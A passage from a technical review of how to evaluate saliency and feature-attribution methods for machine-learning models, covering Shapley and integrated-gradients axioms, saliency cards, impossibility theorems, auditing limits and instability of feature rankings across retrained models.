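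1. A payoff of 1 whenever x1 is present. By the dummy axiom x2 gets nothing, so completeness gives x1 the whole 1.
2. A payoff of 1 whenever x2 is present, which goes to x2 for the same reason.
3. A payoff of −1 when both are present. The features are interchangeable, so each gets −1/2.

Linearity then lets us add the parts: (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1/2, −1/2) = (1/2, 1/2). The same procedure works for any number of features.

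Shapley's version of symmetry is stronger than the one in the table. Under it, two features are interchangeable if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect on v, even if their values differ. In the example, v(x1) and v(x2) are both 1, so x1 and x2 must get equal scores although one has the value 2 and the other 1. Integrated gradients violates this stronger axiom.

Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different set of three axioms. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires a score of 0 for any feature absent from the input. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, the feature's score must not fall.

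Both theorems take v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that researchers calculate v in many ways, and the Shapley values are unique only for a given v. The axioms also apply to v rather than to the model, so a feature that the model ignores may still affect v. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values, calculated from the training data, gave non-zero scores to the seven ignored features, while a version with a fixed baseline gave them zero.

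The conditional version has another weakness when it relies on exact matches in the data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, any one feature identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same score whatever the model's weights. Even a tiny amount of noise added to the records can cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That slightly overstates the problem, since the theorem settles how to divide the credit once someone has justified a choice of v.

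### The uniqueness of integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is unique, but both steps of their argument turned out to be faulty. First, they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Path methods move from the baseline to the input along some route and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. Second, they claimed that among these methods, only the one that follows a straight line respects symmetry.

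Lundstrom and colleagues traced the first fault to an economics theorem about sharing a cost among customers. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so the theorem doesn't carry over, and paths can double back. In the two-feature example, a path could circle from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), then go straight to (2, 1). The circuit takes 1 from x1's score and adds 1 to x2's, for totals of −1/3 and 4/3. This method satisfies all four axioms but gives x1 a negative score even though raising x1 never lowers the output.

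To exclude such cases, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They proved that the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths on which no feature doubles back.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline both belong to this class. Shapley values average over the paths that move one feature at a time, which give (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example. Integrated gradients uses the straight line from the baseline to the input. Weighting the one-feature-at-a-time paths differently would give any split from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so these axioms alone do not determine how to divide the credit.

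The second step failed because symmetry restricts the path only when two features start and end at the same values. As Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021, a method could take the straight line in those cases and a different route otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's work, published in its final form in 2025, repairs the result with further assumptions. Three of its characterisations bear directly on the example:

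- Integrated gradients is the only method that uses a single path without doubling back, respects symmetry and gives the same scores when a feature changes units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Independence from units forces the path to have the same shape for every input, and symmetry makes that shape a straight line.
- It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, independence from units and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, and requires scores in proportion to the features' values. The capped model is such a case, so the scores for (2, 1) must be in the ratio 2 to 1.
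- It is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. This last axiom compares scores per unit of movement: if the output is never more responsive to one feature than to another, the first must not get the higher score per unit. In the example the output always responds equally to both, so x1, which moved twice as far, must get twice the credit.

The first of these theorems excludes Shapley values only because it requires a single path, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify on the grounds that it takes less computation. They admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. Another characterisation starts from products such as x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, where integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of the credit and Shapley values give it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive, but it is also defensible,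 since setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

All these results also assume that the method is defined for the model. Integrated gradients is undefined for max(x1, x2) at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), because the derivatives don't exist anywhere along the line between the two points.

### Two answers to one question

The main objection to the axiomatic approach is that the axioms still allow two answers for the example. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all six axioms in the table, but integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) and Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2). Further tests of the model can't show which is right, because its output is already known for every input. The axioms rule out vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation as measures of contribution, but choosing between the other two methods requires a further assumption, either proportionality or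 Shapley's stronger symmetry.

Not everyone accepts that a faithful explanation must divide up the output, either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that even a trivial model can have two equally valid explanations, one based on Shapley values and the other on the smallest sets of features sufficient for the prediction. For the capped model, SIS gives the second kind of explanation, that x1 alone or x2 alone would have been enough.

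Defenders of the axioms reply that the axioms were never meant to identify a single best method. Sarpong and Commey think the question is usually which axioms the user prefers, not which of two conflicting maps is correct. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that one best method exists, and treat the more specialised axioms as signs of where integrated gradients is suitable. Users can then choose between methods by comparing their stated assumptions rather than their maps.

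Suppose x1 and x2 are debts of $2,000 and $1,000, and a lender's risk score rises with total debt until it reaches a cap at $1,000. Integrated gradients gives the larger debt twice the blame, which makes sense because a dollar of either debt has the same effect. But if x1 and x2 record two missed payments and one bankruptcy, and either would be enough for a refusal, an equal split is easier to defend because the numbers 2 and 1 are counts of different things.

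This reply weakens the claim that faithfulness can be the only standard, because the lender has to look beyond the model to choose between the assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement* describes faithfulness as a single requirement that leaves some choices open, and cites a later paper in which Jacovi and Goldberg themselves called it "vague and incomplete". On this view, the setting and purpose of an explanation help determine what claim about the model its scores represent, and faithfulness is the test of whether that claim is true.

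## The case for matching a method's attributes to the user's task

If the purpose of an explanation helps determine what its scores should mean, people with different purposes may need different methods. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) drew this conclusion in *Beyond Faithfulness* and went further, calling faithfulness "not a productive goal" for saliency methods because these methods are abstractions, which have to omit part of the model. They compared saliency methods to test accuracy, which also leaves out most of what a model does, so people who need to know more use other measures alongside it.

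On this view, a user should ask what information about the model the task requires. Sundararajan and colleagues presented their axioms as requirements for every method, whereas Boggust and colleagues describe attributes that users can trade against each other. No single test therefore qualifies or disqualifies a method for everyone.

Boggust and colleagues published the final version of *Saliency Cards* in June 2023. It lists ten of these attributes, while the 2022 version listed nine and called them dimensions. They derived the attributes from 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations of such methods. A saliency card describes how one method works, shows an example, and summarises any published tests of each attribute in a short entry. A public repository contains a template and finished cards, including those for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

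Boggust and colleagues break faithfulness into parts that a user can consider separately, chiefly sensitivity to the input, the label and the model. They disagree with those who put faithfulness first over whether a user may give up one of those parts. The dispute is narrower than the 2022 wording suggests, because Jacovi and Goldberg don't demand perfect faithfulness either.

### The ten attributes

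Five attributes concern methodology, which is how a method calculates its scores.

- Determinism: the method returns the same map every time it runs on the same input and model. A dermatologist checking for melanoma would want this, because two runs of LIME can mark different parts of a lesion. Someone without access to the model's internals may accept random variation in order to use RISE.
- Hyperparameter dependence: how many settings the user must choose, and how much they affect the map. Users normally want this to be low. A hospital that leaves the settings to a software vendor has reason to avoid integrated gradients, because a poor baseline can hide a fracture. A team with time for tuning may accept SmoothGrad's settings in return for a cleaner map.
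- Model agnosticism: the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A developer comparing an image network with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) needs a method that runs on both. One who works only with convolutional networks can give this up and use Grad-CAM.
- Computational efficiency: how quickly the method produces a map. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. At 10 seconds per map they would take 50 minutes, and at 0.01 seconds they would take 3 seconds. A researcher studying one disputed image can afford to wait.
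- Semantic directness: how easily the intended users can understand what a score represents. A newcomer exploring a text model may find a set of words that is sufficient for the prediction easier to understand than Shapley values. Radiologists may not mind a less direct method, since they already read magnetic resonance scans with a limited knowledge of the physics.

Three more attributes are the kinds of sensitivity defined in the first section. They describe whether the map responds to changes that matter in the input, the target label and the model.

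- Input sensitivity: this matters to someone investigating an attack. In one example, a watermark changed a network's label for a photograph from "salt shaker" to "water jug", and Grad-CAM marked the watermark as most important. A user of SmoothGrad gives up some input sensitivity for a less cluttered map.
- Label sensitivity: the biologist who compares maps for several target molecules depends on this. A lender whose model produces only a risk score has no second label to compare.
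- Model sensitivity: a developer who has trained a model further for a new task needs this to see the effect, since two similar maps could wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone comparing different inputs to one fixed model could do without it.

The last two concern perceptibility.

- Minimality: the map marks few unnecessary features. A medical record may contain thousands of entries, and a map that marks most of them is hard to use. Radiologists may prefer less minimality. They use background noise in a scan to judge how uncertain it is, so a very clean map could look more certain than it should.
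- Perceptual correspondence: what a viewer sees matches the scores behind it. With a black baseline, integrated gradients can produce a recognisable picture even from a network with random weights. A doctor who saw bright areas of a mammogram marked in this way might order unnecessary treatment. A researcher who combines scores over a whole dataset doesn't rely on how a single map looks.

### Comparing methods by their methodology

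Boggust and colleagues collected the methodological attributes of 11 methods. The table shows five of them. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for one 224-by-224-pixel photograph, measured with default settings on ResNet-50 and a single graphics processor.

| Method | Same map on every run? | What the user sets | Access needed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Yes | Nothing | Gradients | 0.01 seconds |
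| Grad-CAM | Yes | Layer, way of enlarging the grid | Gradients and a convolutional layer | 0.01 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, unless the baseline is random | Baseline, approximation of the integral | Gradients | 0.1 seconds |
| RISE | No | Masking value, way of generating masks | Inputs and outputs | 0.1 seconds |
| Kernel SHAP | No | Replacement values, linear model, regularisation | Inputs and outputs | 10 seconds |

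The biologist who uses models through web pages cannot use the first three methods, as the access column shows. A hospital that has access to its model's internals but wants the same map on every run can rule out RISE and Kernel SHAP. If it also wants to avoid choosing a baseline, it is left with vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM.

This is the most dependable part of a card. A method's algorithm determines whether it uses random numbers or needs gradients, so nobody has to interpret an experiment to fill in those entries. The running times are less certain because Boggust and colleagues expect them to vary with the software, model, settings and type of data.

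### What the interviews found

For the published version, Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people. Eight were the experienced users whose habits were described earlier, and the ninth was a radiologist unfamiliar with machine learning. (MIT News reports eight people, and the paper's appendix lists the radiologist as both the eighth and the ninth participant.) The interviewers explained each attribute with a definition and an example, and participants discussed which attributes mattered for their work.

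Participants differed on whether they wanted minimality and whether they needed input sensitivity. According to MIT News, no two had the same priorities, even when they had the same role.

That last result is less striking than it sounds. If people only marked each of the ten attributes as important or unimportant, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 possible answers, and nine people choosing at random would all differ about 97 per cent of the time. Even people who largely agreed could easily differ on one attribute. The direct conflicts over minimality and input sensitivity are better evidence, because no method can satisfy both people if the attribute has a drawback.

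Participants also agreed to some extent. None of the eight people who rated label sensitivity called it unimportant, and only one person called model sensitivity unimportant. This helps the case for faithfulness, because a map that ignores the label or the model can hardly represent how the model reached its output. However, the paper's text says one participant wanted non-determinism, while its chart lists determinism as "nice to have" for the same person.

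For the 2022 version, Boggust and colleagues interviewed three radiologists, for about 30 minutes each, to choose between methods. They concluded that radiologists needed determinism and perceptual correspondence but could do without minimality and semantic directness, so vanilla gradient might suit them better than LIME. But they also noted in a table that saturated gradients can hide the signal from important features, so the method they favoured had a known weakness in one of the two attributes they considered necessary. A list of attributes helps users compare methods, but they still have to decide how serious each weakness is.

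Everyone interviewed for the published version said that the cards' short descriptions helped them prioritise attributes and compare methods. The radiologist was able to help choose a method. These are opinions, given to the cards' designers. The interviews did not compare participants with people who had no cards, or test whether the chosen methods led to better decisions. They support the modest claim that people have different preferences and can express them in the cards' vocabulary.

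### The conflict between speed and generality

Boggust and colleagues could not find a method that was both fast and applicable to any model. MIT News quotes Boggust wondering whether someone could create one or whether the two aims conflict in theory.

Their timings probably understate the gap. RISE, which is model-agnostic, took 0.1 seconds, about as long as integrated gradients, but the timed run probably used far fewer masks than the 8,000 Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet-50. Using 8,000 masks in that time would mean processing 80,000 images a second, on hardware that needed about 0.01 seconds for a single vanilla gradient map. Using fewer masks also makes the map noisier.

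A method can't be both model-agnostic and fast if it must give exact scores for individual pixels. Suppose a user knows that a model is linear but doesn't know its weights. If the model takes 150,528 pixel values as input, it has 150,528 weights and a constant. Backpropagation returns all the weights in one pass. A user who sees only the output learns one number per run, so finding the weights and the constant takes 150,529 runs. A faster model-agnostic method must score fewer features, assume more about the model, or do much of the computation in advance.

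Some recent methods get more information from each run. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) introduces OddSHAP, which needs no access to the model's internals. It uses the fact that v(S), the output when only the features in S are present, can be split into two parts:

odd part = [v(S) − v(all features except S)] / 2

even part = [v(S) + v(all features except S)] / 2

The even part contributes nothing to Shapley values, so the method fits only the odd part. The two-feature example, min(x1 + x2, 1), shows why:

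| Features kept | v(S) | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the odd part, adding x1 raises the value by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, the same as for the whole function. In the even part, adding x1 raises the value by 1/2 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The same holds for x2.

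*ShapleyOG* (2026) also uses the odd part. Its tests use 14 or 16 features for image models and up to 111 for tabular data. Scoring 14 regions of a photograph is a much smaller problem than scoring its 150,528 pixel values, so these estimators narrow the gap mainly for users who can accept scores for regions rather than individual pixel values.

Doing the work in advance saves more time per map. FastSHAP, which predates the saliency cards, trains a second network, the explainer, to predict Shapley values. As *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes it, the explainer takes an input and returns the score of every feature in one forward pass. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a similar approach for text:

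1. Calculate Shapley values for a set of training texts with a slow but stable sampling method.
2. Train a language network to reproduce those scores from the text alone, by minimising the squared error.
3. For each new text, run only the trained network. The original model does not have to process any masked copies.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a single-pass explainer can meet the millisecond time limits of production risk systems. Such an explainer can also be model-agnostic, since training it requires only the model's outputs.

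An explainer trained to predict Shapley values suits a lender that explains thousands of decisions by one model, but not a biologist with a single sequence. If preparing the explainer takes a million runs of the model and a direct calculation takes 2,000 per input, the explainer saves runs only after 500 inputs. Its own errors also add to any in the values it learned from.

A card should also record that the trained explainer has no model sensitivity between retrainings. It receives the input but not the model, so if the lender replaces its credit model, the explainer keeps returning the old scores until someone retrains it. This trade of model sensitivity for speed and generality is much what Boggust and colleagues would expect, but a lender could not safely accept it.

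### Which attributes users can give up

The 2022 paper gives guided backpropagation as an example of a method that could still suit someone comparing inputs to one fixed model, even though its maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights in a network's higher layers. This is a weak example because, if replacing most of what a network has learned barely changes a map, the differences between two maps may come from the inputs rather than the model. A user who wants to know how the model treats two inputs therefore needs some model sensitivity too. Users can reasonably trade minimality for speed, but a map that lacks model sensitivity may have little to do with the model they are studying.

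The paper's evidence that guided backpropagation is sensitive to the input is also weak. It comes from a test that shifts every input value by a constant, without changing the model's output, and checks that the map stays the same. A blank map would pass this test, so any card that relied on the test alone would have the same weakness.

The published version lists more tests, 33 in all. Fifteen concern input sensitivity, eight model sensitivity, five perceptual correspondence and three minimality. Only two concern label sensitivity, although none of the people asked had called it unimportant.

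Some of the categories also combine different properties. Input sensitivity includes both the max-sensitivity measure of Yeh and colleagues, which gives a perfect score to a map that never changes, and tests of whether the output falls when high-scoring features are removed. A method can do well on one and badly on the other, and a single rating for "input sensitivity" would not show the difference.

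Perceptual correspondence has a more serious problem, because its five tests include one called "plausibility" and others that measure how well the map overlaps with regions people have marked. If a pneumonia model relied on a hospital's printed tag, a map that correctly marked the tag would do badly on these tests, even if viewers understood it perfectly. The definition has also changed since 2022, when it required the visible signal to reflect the model's confidence, which is different from both plausibility and an accurate display of the scores.

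Better categories may be possible. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) groups its metrics by four properties it defines, and in most cases metrics in the same group ranked saliency methods similarly. Those rankings come from models with 100 per cent accuracy on tests of logical relations, so metrics in the same group may agree less for ordinary models.

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their labels of "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive" can be subjective. If a published test shows only that one method outscored another, both may have passed, both may have failed, or only the better one may have passed. They therefore also require a written summary on the card.

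A single card for a whole method can also be too coarse. The 2022 table lists SHAP as giving zero importance to features that have no effect on the model, which is true of marginal Shapley values but not of conditional ones. A lender who trusted the table and used conditional values could send applicants a false reason. SHAP needs at least two cards, or one that labels each entry by version.

### Evidence that the best method varies

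Matching methods to tasks makes sense only if the ranking of methods changes from one task to another. User studies offer some evidence that it does. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one in which people used saliency maps to work out what strategy an image model had learned. The vanilla gradient was the worst method for a model that relied on the backgrounds of photographs, but the best for one that relied on fine details of leaves.

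The proposed explanation for the result is that gradients fluctuate between neighbouring pixels, so one large important region appears as many scattered patches. This obscures an important background but does little harm when the important features are small. Two datasets cannot establish this hypothesis.

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which maps from one method helped participants a great deal, while maps from two others made them perform worse. One of those two methods marked too few positions and the other too many. This supports matching minimality to the task rather than maximising it.

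Both results support the idea behind saliency cards more than the cards themselves. A user who read on a card that the vanilla gradient was noisy could not tell from that alone that it suited leaves. The user would also have to know whether the model relied on large regions or fine details, which is often what people want to learn from a saliency map.

Results from one model and dataset may not apply to another. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) tested saliency methods on several sets of photographs and concluded that researchers need to evaluate the dataset, model and method together. For a user, this means using a card to shortlist methods, then testing those methods on the model in question.

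### Later work on documentation

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) sorts explanations by the question the user is asking and by their level of detail. It separates "Why did the model make this prediction?" from "Why did it choose class A over class B?" Two users who both want a map for "pneumonia" may therefore need different targets, one the pneumonia score and the other the difference between the pneumonia and bronchitis scores.

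Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for each study that uses attribution scores, rather than a card for each method. They argue that every method relies on assumptions, so a study should report its assumptions along with its heatmap or ranking. A lender's report could then state that it used marginal Shapley values and specify which applicants served as the reference. A general card for SHAP cannot contain these details.

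For medical devices, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose an "explainability card". They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices, and do not cite the saliency cards. One part of their card records the method, the intended audience, the task, the model and known failures. The other reports measurements for four criteria:

1. Consistency, which is stability under small changes such as noise or movement of the patient.
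2. Plausibility, measured against expert labels or another known answer.
3. Fidelity, their term for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness, which requires tests with medical professionals.

As an example, they measured the first three criteria for two relatives of Grad-CAM on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Rotating the images or lowering the simulated X-ray dose changed the maps noticeably, although the model's accuracy was stable. Because the measurements come from a particular model and set of images, a hospital could learn more from such a card than from a general description of either method.

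However, this card does not let users trade off all the criteria freely. Lago and colleagues want a method to pass the first three in order before anyone tests it with clinicians, though they set no thresholds and allow that some applications may put more weight on consistency and others on fidelity. The fixed order saves medical staff time, but because plausibility comes before fidelity, evaluators could reject a map that reveals a flaw in the model. In Lago and colleagues' own example, a flawed model separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. Evaluators could dismiss a map showing this as implausible before checking whether it was faithful.

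## The case for testing the end task directly, or avoiding saliency methods

Users of saliency cards and explainability cards must still judge whether a method with the right attributes will help with a particular decision. Other researchers would replace that judgement with a test. The user first states what the map is for, such as telling a rejected applicant what to change, and then checks whether the map gives the right answer. If something simpler answers the question better, the user doesn't need a map.

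On this view, general properties are the wrong basis for choosing a method. The main support is a proof by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, that a method can satisfy the completeness and linearity axioms, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, and still be no better than random guessing at showing how a model behaves near an input. The tasks they have in mind are recourse, which means working out how a person should change an input to get a better result, and finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the prediction.

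### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Suppose a lender's approval score depends on x, an applicant's total credit limit in thousands of dollars. The applicant's limit is 4 and the baseline is 0. Here are three models the lender might be using:

| Model | Score up to x = 2 | Score above x = 2 | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Attribution of x | Effect of a slightly higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
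| Steady | x | x | 0 | 4 | 4 | Score rises |
| Peaked | 3x | 8 − x | 0 | 4 | 4 | Score falls |
| Dipped | 4 − x | x | 4 | 4 | 0 | Score rises |

With only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness gives an attribution of f(4) − f(0). The steady and peaked models therefore get the same attribution, although the applicant should ask for a higher limit under the steady model and a lower one under the peaked model. The dipped model gets an attribution of 0, yet it responds to x as strongly as the steady model. All three attributions correctly measure the change from the baseline, but they don't show whether the applicant should ask for a higher or lower limit. The vanilla gradient fails completeness but does show this, because it is 1 for the steady and dipped models and −1 for the peaked model.

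The problem remains with more features. If the score is a sum of functions, one per feature, linearity makes the attribution of x depend only on x's function, so the table still applies.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise the example. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has within a distance δ of the input, such as rising or falling, and decides by some rule that uses only the attribution. Let p0 be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with one behaviour, and p1 its lowest chance over all models with the other. Then for every complete and linear method,

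p0 + p1 ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee more than guessing does.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must give some weight to values outside the interval in question, and a single training record there is enough. Second, the model class must be rich enough to contain both behaviours, each continued by straight lines outside the interval. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal how they behave. The proof covers SHAP with marginal averages. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averages but leave it to later work.

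The proof fixes the model's behaviour inside the interval, then changes the line's slope outside it until the output at the baseline gives the desired attribution. The steep rise below 2 in the peaked model serves this purpose. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same attribution, and a rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike. If it answers "rising" with probability 0.8, it is right 80 per cent of the time for the rising model and 20 per cent for the falling one.

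Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion from attributions. The study took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The dipped model shows why values close to zero don't imply that there is no effect.

### From the worst case to the typical one

The theorem concerns the worst case, as a defender of SHAP can point out. It takes the lowest chance over every model in the class, including models that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that the data or the training procedure could add structure that makes attributions more informative in practice, but they offer a calculation and experiments to show that the problem is not confined to rare cases.

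The calculation averages over a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, the input x = 1, and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. For a = 1, the output is 0 at the input and averages 0.64 over the baseline, so the attribution is −0.64, while the slope at the input is +1. The attribution and slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens for about 31 per cent of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the error rate stays between 25 and 50 per cent for a range of such baselines, though they assume that the baseline averages zero. They chose this family to make the point, so the percentage is weak evidence about trained networks.

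The researchers ran their experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test examples. To find out how a model behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and ran the model on 20 altered copies. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the feature was among the most influential fifth of features.

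SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

These results weaken the worst-case reply, but only for questions about small changes. Both tasks suit methods that describe how the model behaves near the input. The image tests also changed single pixels, which may barely affect a prediction, so they reveal little about maps that mark whole regions. The networks were small even for 2022. A lender may instead want to know how an applicant differs from a reference applicant, and neither the theorem nor the experiments show that SHAP is poorly suited to that question.

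### Running the model instead

To find out what happens when an input changes, a user can change it and run the model. In the lending example, running each model at a limit of 4.5 gives 4.5 from the steady model and 3.5 from the peaked one. The gradient gives the same answer with less computation when the change is small enough. How small the change must be varies from model to model, and the gradient doesn't reveal it. Bilodeau and colleagues state that one size works for a whole class of models, but this is too strong, since a model can be flat at the input and turn sharply just beside it.

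Checking a whole range of values takes more runs. Suppose a feature can move anywhere within a range of length δ, and the user wants to know whether the output ever changes by ε or more. Without further assumptions, the output could have a spike too narrow to find. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore assume that it changes by at most L for each unit that the feature moves. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a peak of height 0.1 away from the ends of the range must be at least 0.2 wide at its base. A random test point then has at least a 20 per cent chance of landing on it, and 20 points all miss it about 1 per cent of the time. In general, n runs miss the change with probability

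(1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a change where there is none.

When several features can change together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels that can each vary by 5 per cent, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 per cent change in output more than 90 per cent of the time. This takes a little over three minutes at 0.01 seconds a run, but almost 17 hours with a language model that takes three seconds to respond. Brute force therefore works for a suspected watermark but not for all the pixels in a photograph.

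Direct testing also requires permission to run the model on inputs the tester chooses, which applicants and consumer groups rarely have. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and the company's explanation. They treat an explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule meant to match the model within that region. The auditor can check the rule only if other sampled cases fall in the same region.

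In high dimensions, few cases fall within the region an explanation covers. If 20 features are independent and evenly spread, a region that covers half of each feature's range contains (1/2)²⁰ of all cases, or about one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditors need more cases as the regions get smaller, and conclude that an outside auditor must have more access to the model. Their framework covers LIME and gradient-based methods but not Shapley values, which don't come with a region. A company could therefore send customers invented LIME or gradient-based explanations, and the customers couldn't prove it by comparing them, however many they compared.

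### Choosing a neighbourhood

When running the model for every question takes too much compute, people still need a summary, which has to leave something out. Han and colleagues show that gradient methods, like LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, are linear fits to the model. The gradient methods match the model's slopes instead of its outputs. Vanilla gradient does this in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the input, SmoothGrad over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients along the line from the baseline to the input.

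Their result about good and bad neighbourhoods is a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input where its worst error is at least d.

The proof is short. At the input where the explanation is most wrong, its error is at least d, because no simple model can keep its largest error below d. The bad neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to that point. The proof applies to any kind of model or data, but it shows nothing useful when d is zero, as it is when the model is itself simple.

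In the two-feature example, min(x1 + x2, 1), let x1 vary from 0 to 2 and x2 from 0 to 1. The best linear model is 1/3 + (x1 + x2)/3, which is off by at most 1/3, so d = 1/3. The vanilla gradient at (2, 1) corresponds to a constant output of 1, which is exact near the input but off by 1 at (0, 0).

The theorem is weaker than its name may suggest. The bad neighbourhood can include distant inputs that the user may not care about, and the large error may occur at only one point. A developer who wants to know what small changes would do can use the gradient without worrying about (0, 0). The theorem does rule out an explanation that is best for every purpose, so a user has to decide which changes to the input matter before comparing methods.

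Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a rule called model recovery. If the model is simple enough to be its own explanation, the method should return that model for at least one choice of neighbourhood. For the linear model 3x1 + x2 from the first section, at the input (1, 10), vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, (3, 1), and pass. Integrated gradients, input times gradient, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion fail because, with a zero baseline, they return the weights times the input, (3, 10).

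Han and colleagues therefore recommend the following:

- For continuous data, use vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad or a version of LIME that adds continuous noise. Integrated gradients also qualifies if the user leaves out the multiplication by the input.
- For binary data, where each feature is simply present or absent, use LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion.
- For features with several separate values, design a new method, because none of these methods passes.

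Within each group, the user picks the neighbourhood that suits the task.

This rule, like the completeness axiom, assumes a particular question. The scores (3, 10) fail only because the rule requires weights, whereas completeness requires contributions. Users who have chosen one of these questions can apply the matching rule, but neither rule determines which question they should choose.

Han and colleagues found the same dependence in experiments. They trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics and tested how well each method identified unimportant features. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and input times gradient did best when the test replaced those features with zero, while vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise to them. Someone who tests methods with changes unlike those in the real task may therefore choose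 the wrong method.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A different theorem is relevant to lenders and researchers who want one ranking of features to hold for every version of a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), three independent researchers, claim in their May preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. In their unusual usage, a "stable" ranking is the same for every retrained model, and a "complete" one orders every pair of features, with no ties. The scores are global, measuring a feature's importance to the whole model rather than to one prediction.

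The proof assumes that two models exist which rank a pair of features in opposite orders. In the earlier lender example, every applicant had either changed jobs and moved house or done neither. One training run might produce a model that uses only the job change, and another a model that uses only the house move. Both models make the same predictions for every real applicant. A faithful ranking must put the job change first for one model and the house move first for the other, so no single ranking without ties can be faithful to both.

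This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple and say the value lies in the framing. They also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumption, not that the assumption holds for a given dataset. Their argument that correlation makes opposite rankings inevitable requires that training treat the features symmetrically and that exact ties never occur, and they call their argument about ties informal.

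One paper reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, a figure that needs independent confirmation. Another reason for caution is that the paper wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem means that retraining a model may change its feature ranking even if the predictions stay the same. It doesn't show that a saliency map of one fixed model is unfaithful, and a lender can still rank the features of the model it uses. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the SHAP importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting features that can't be separated as tied. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general, but it is less suitable for a refusal letter because the average would mix in reasons from models that never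 assessed the applicant.

### Models built to be interpretable

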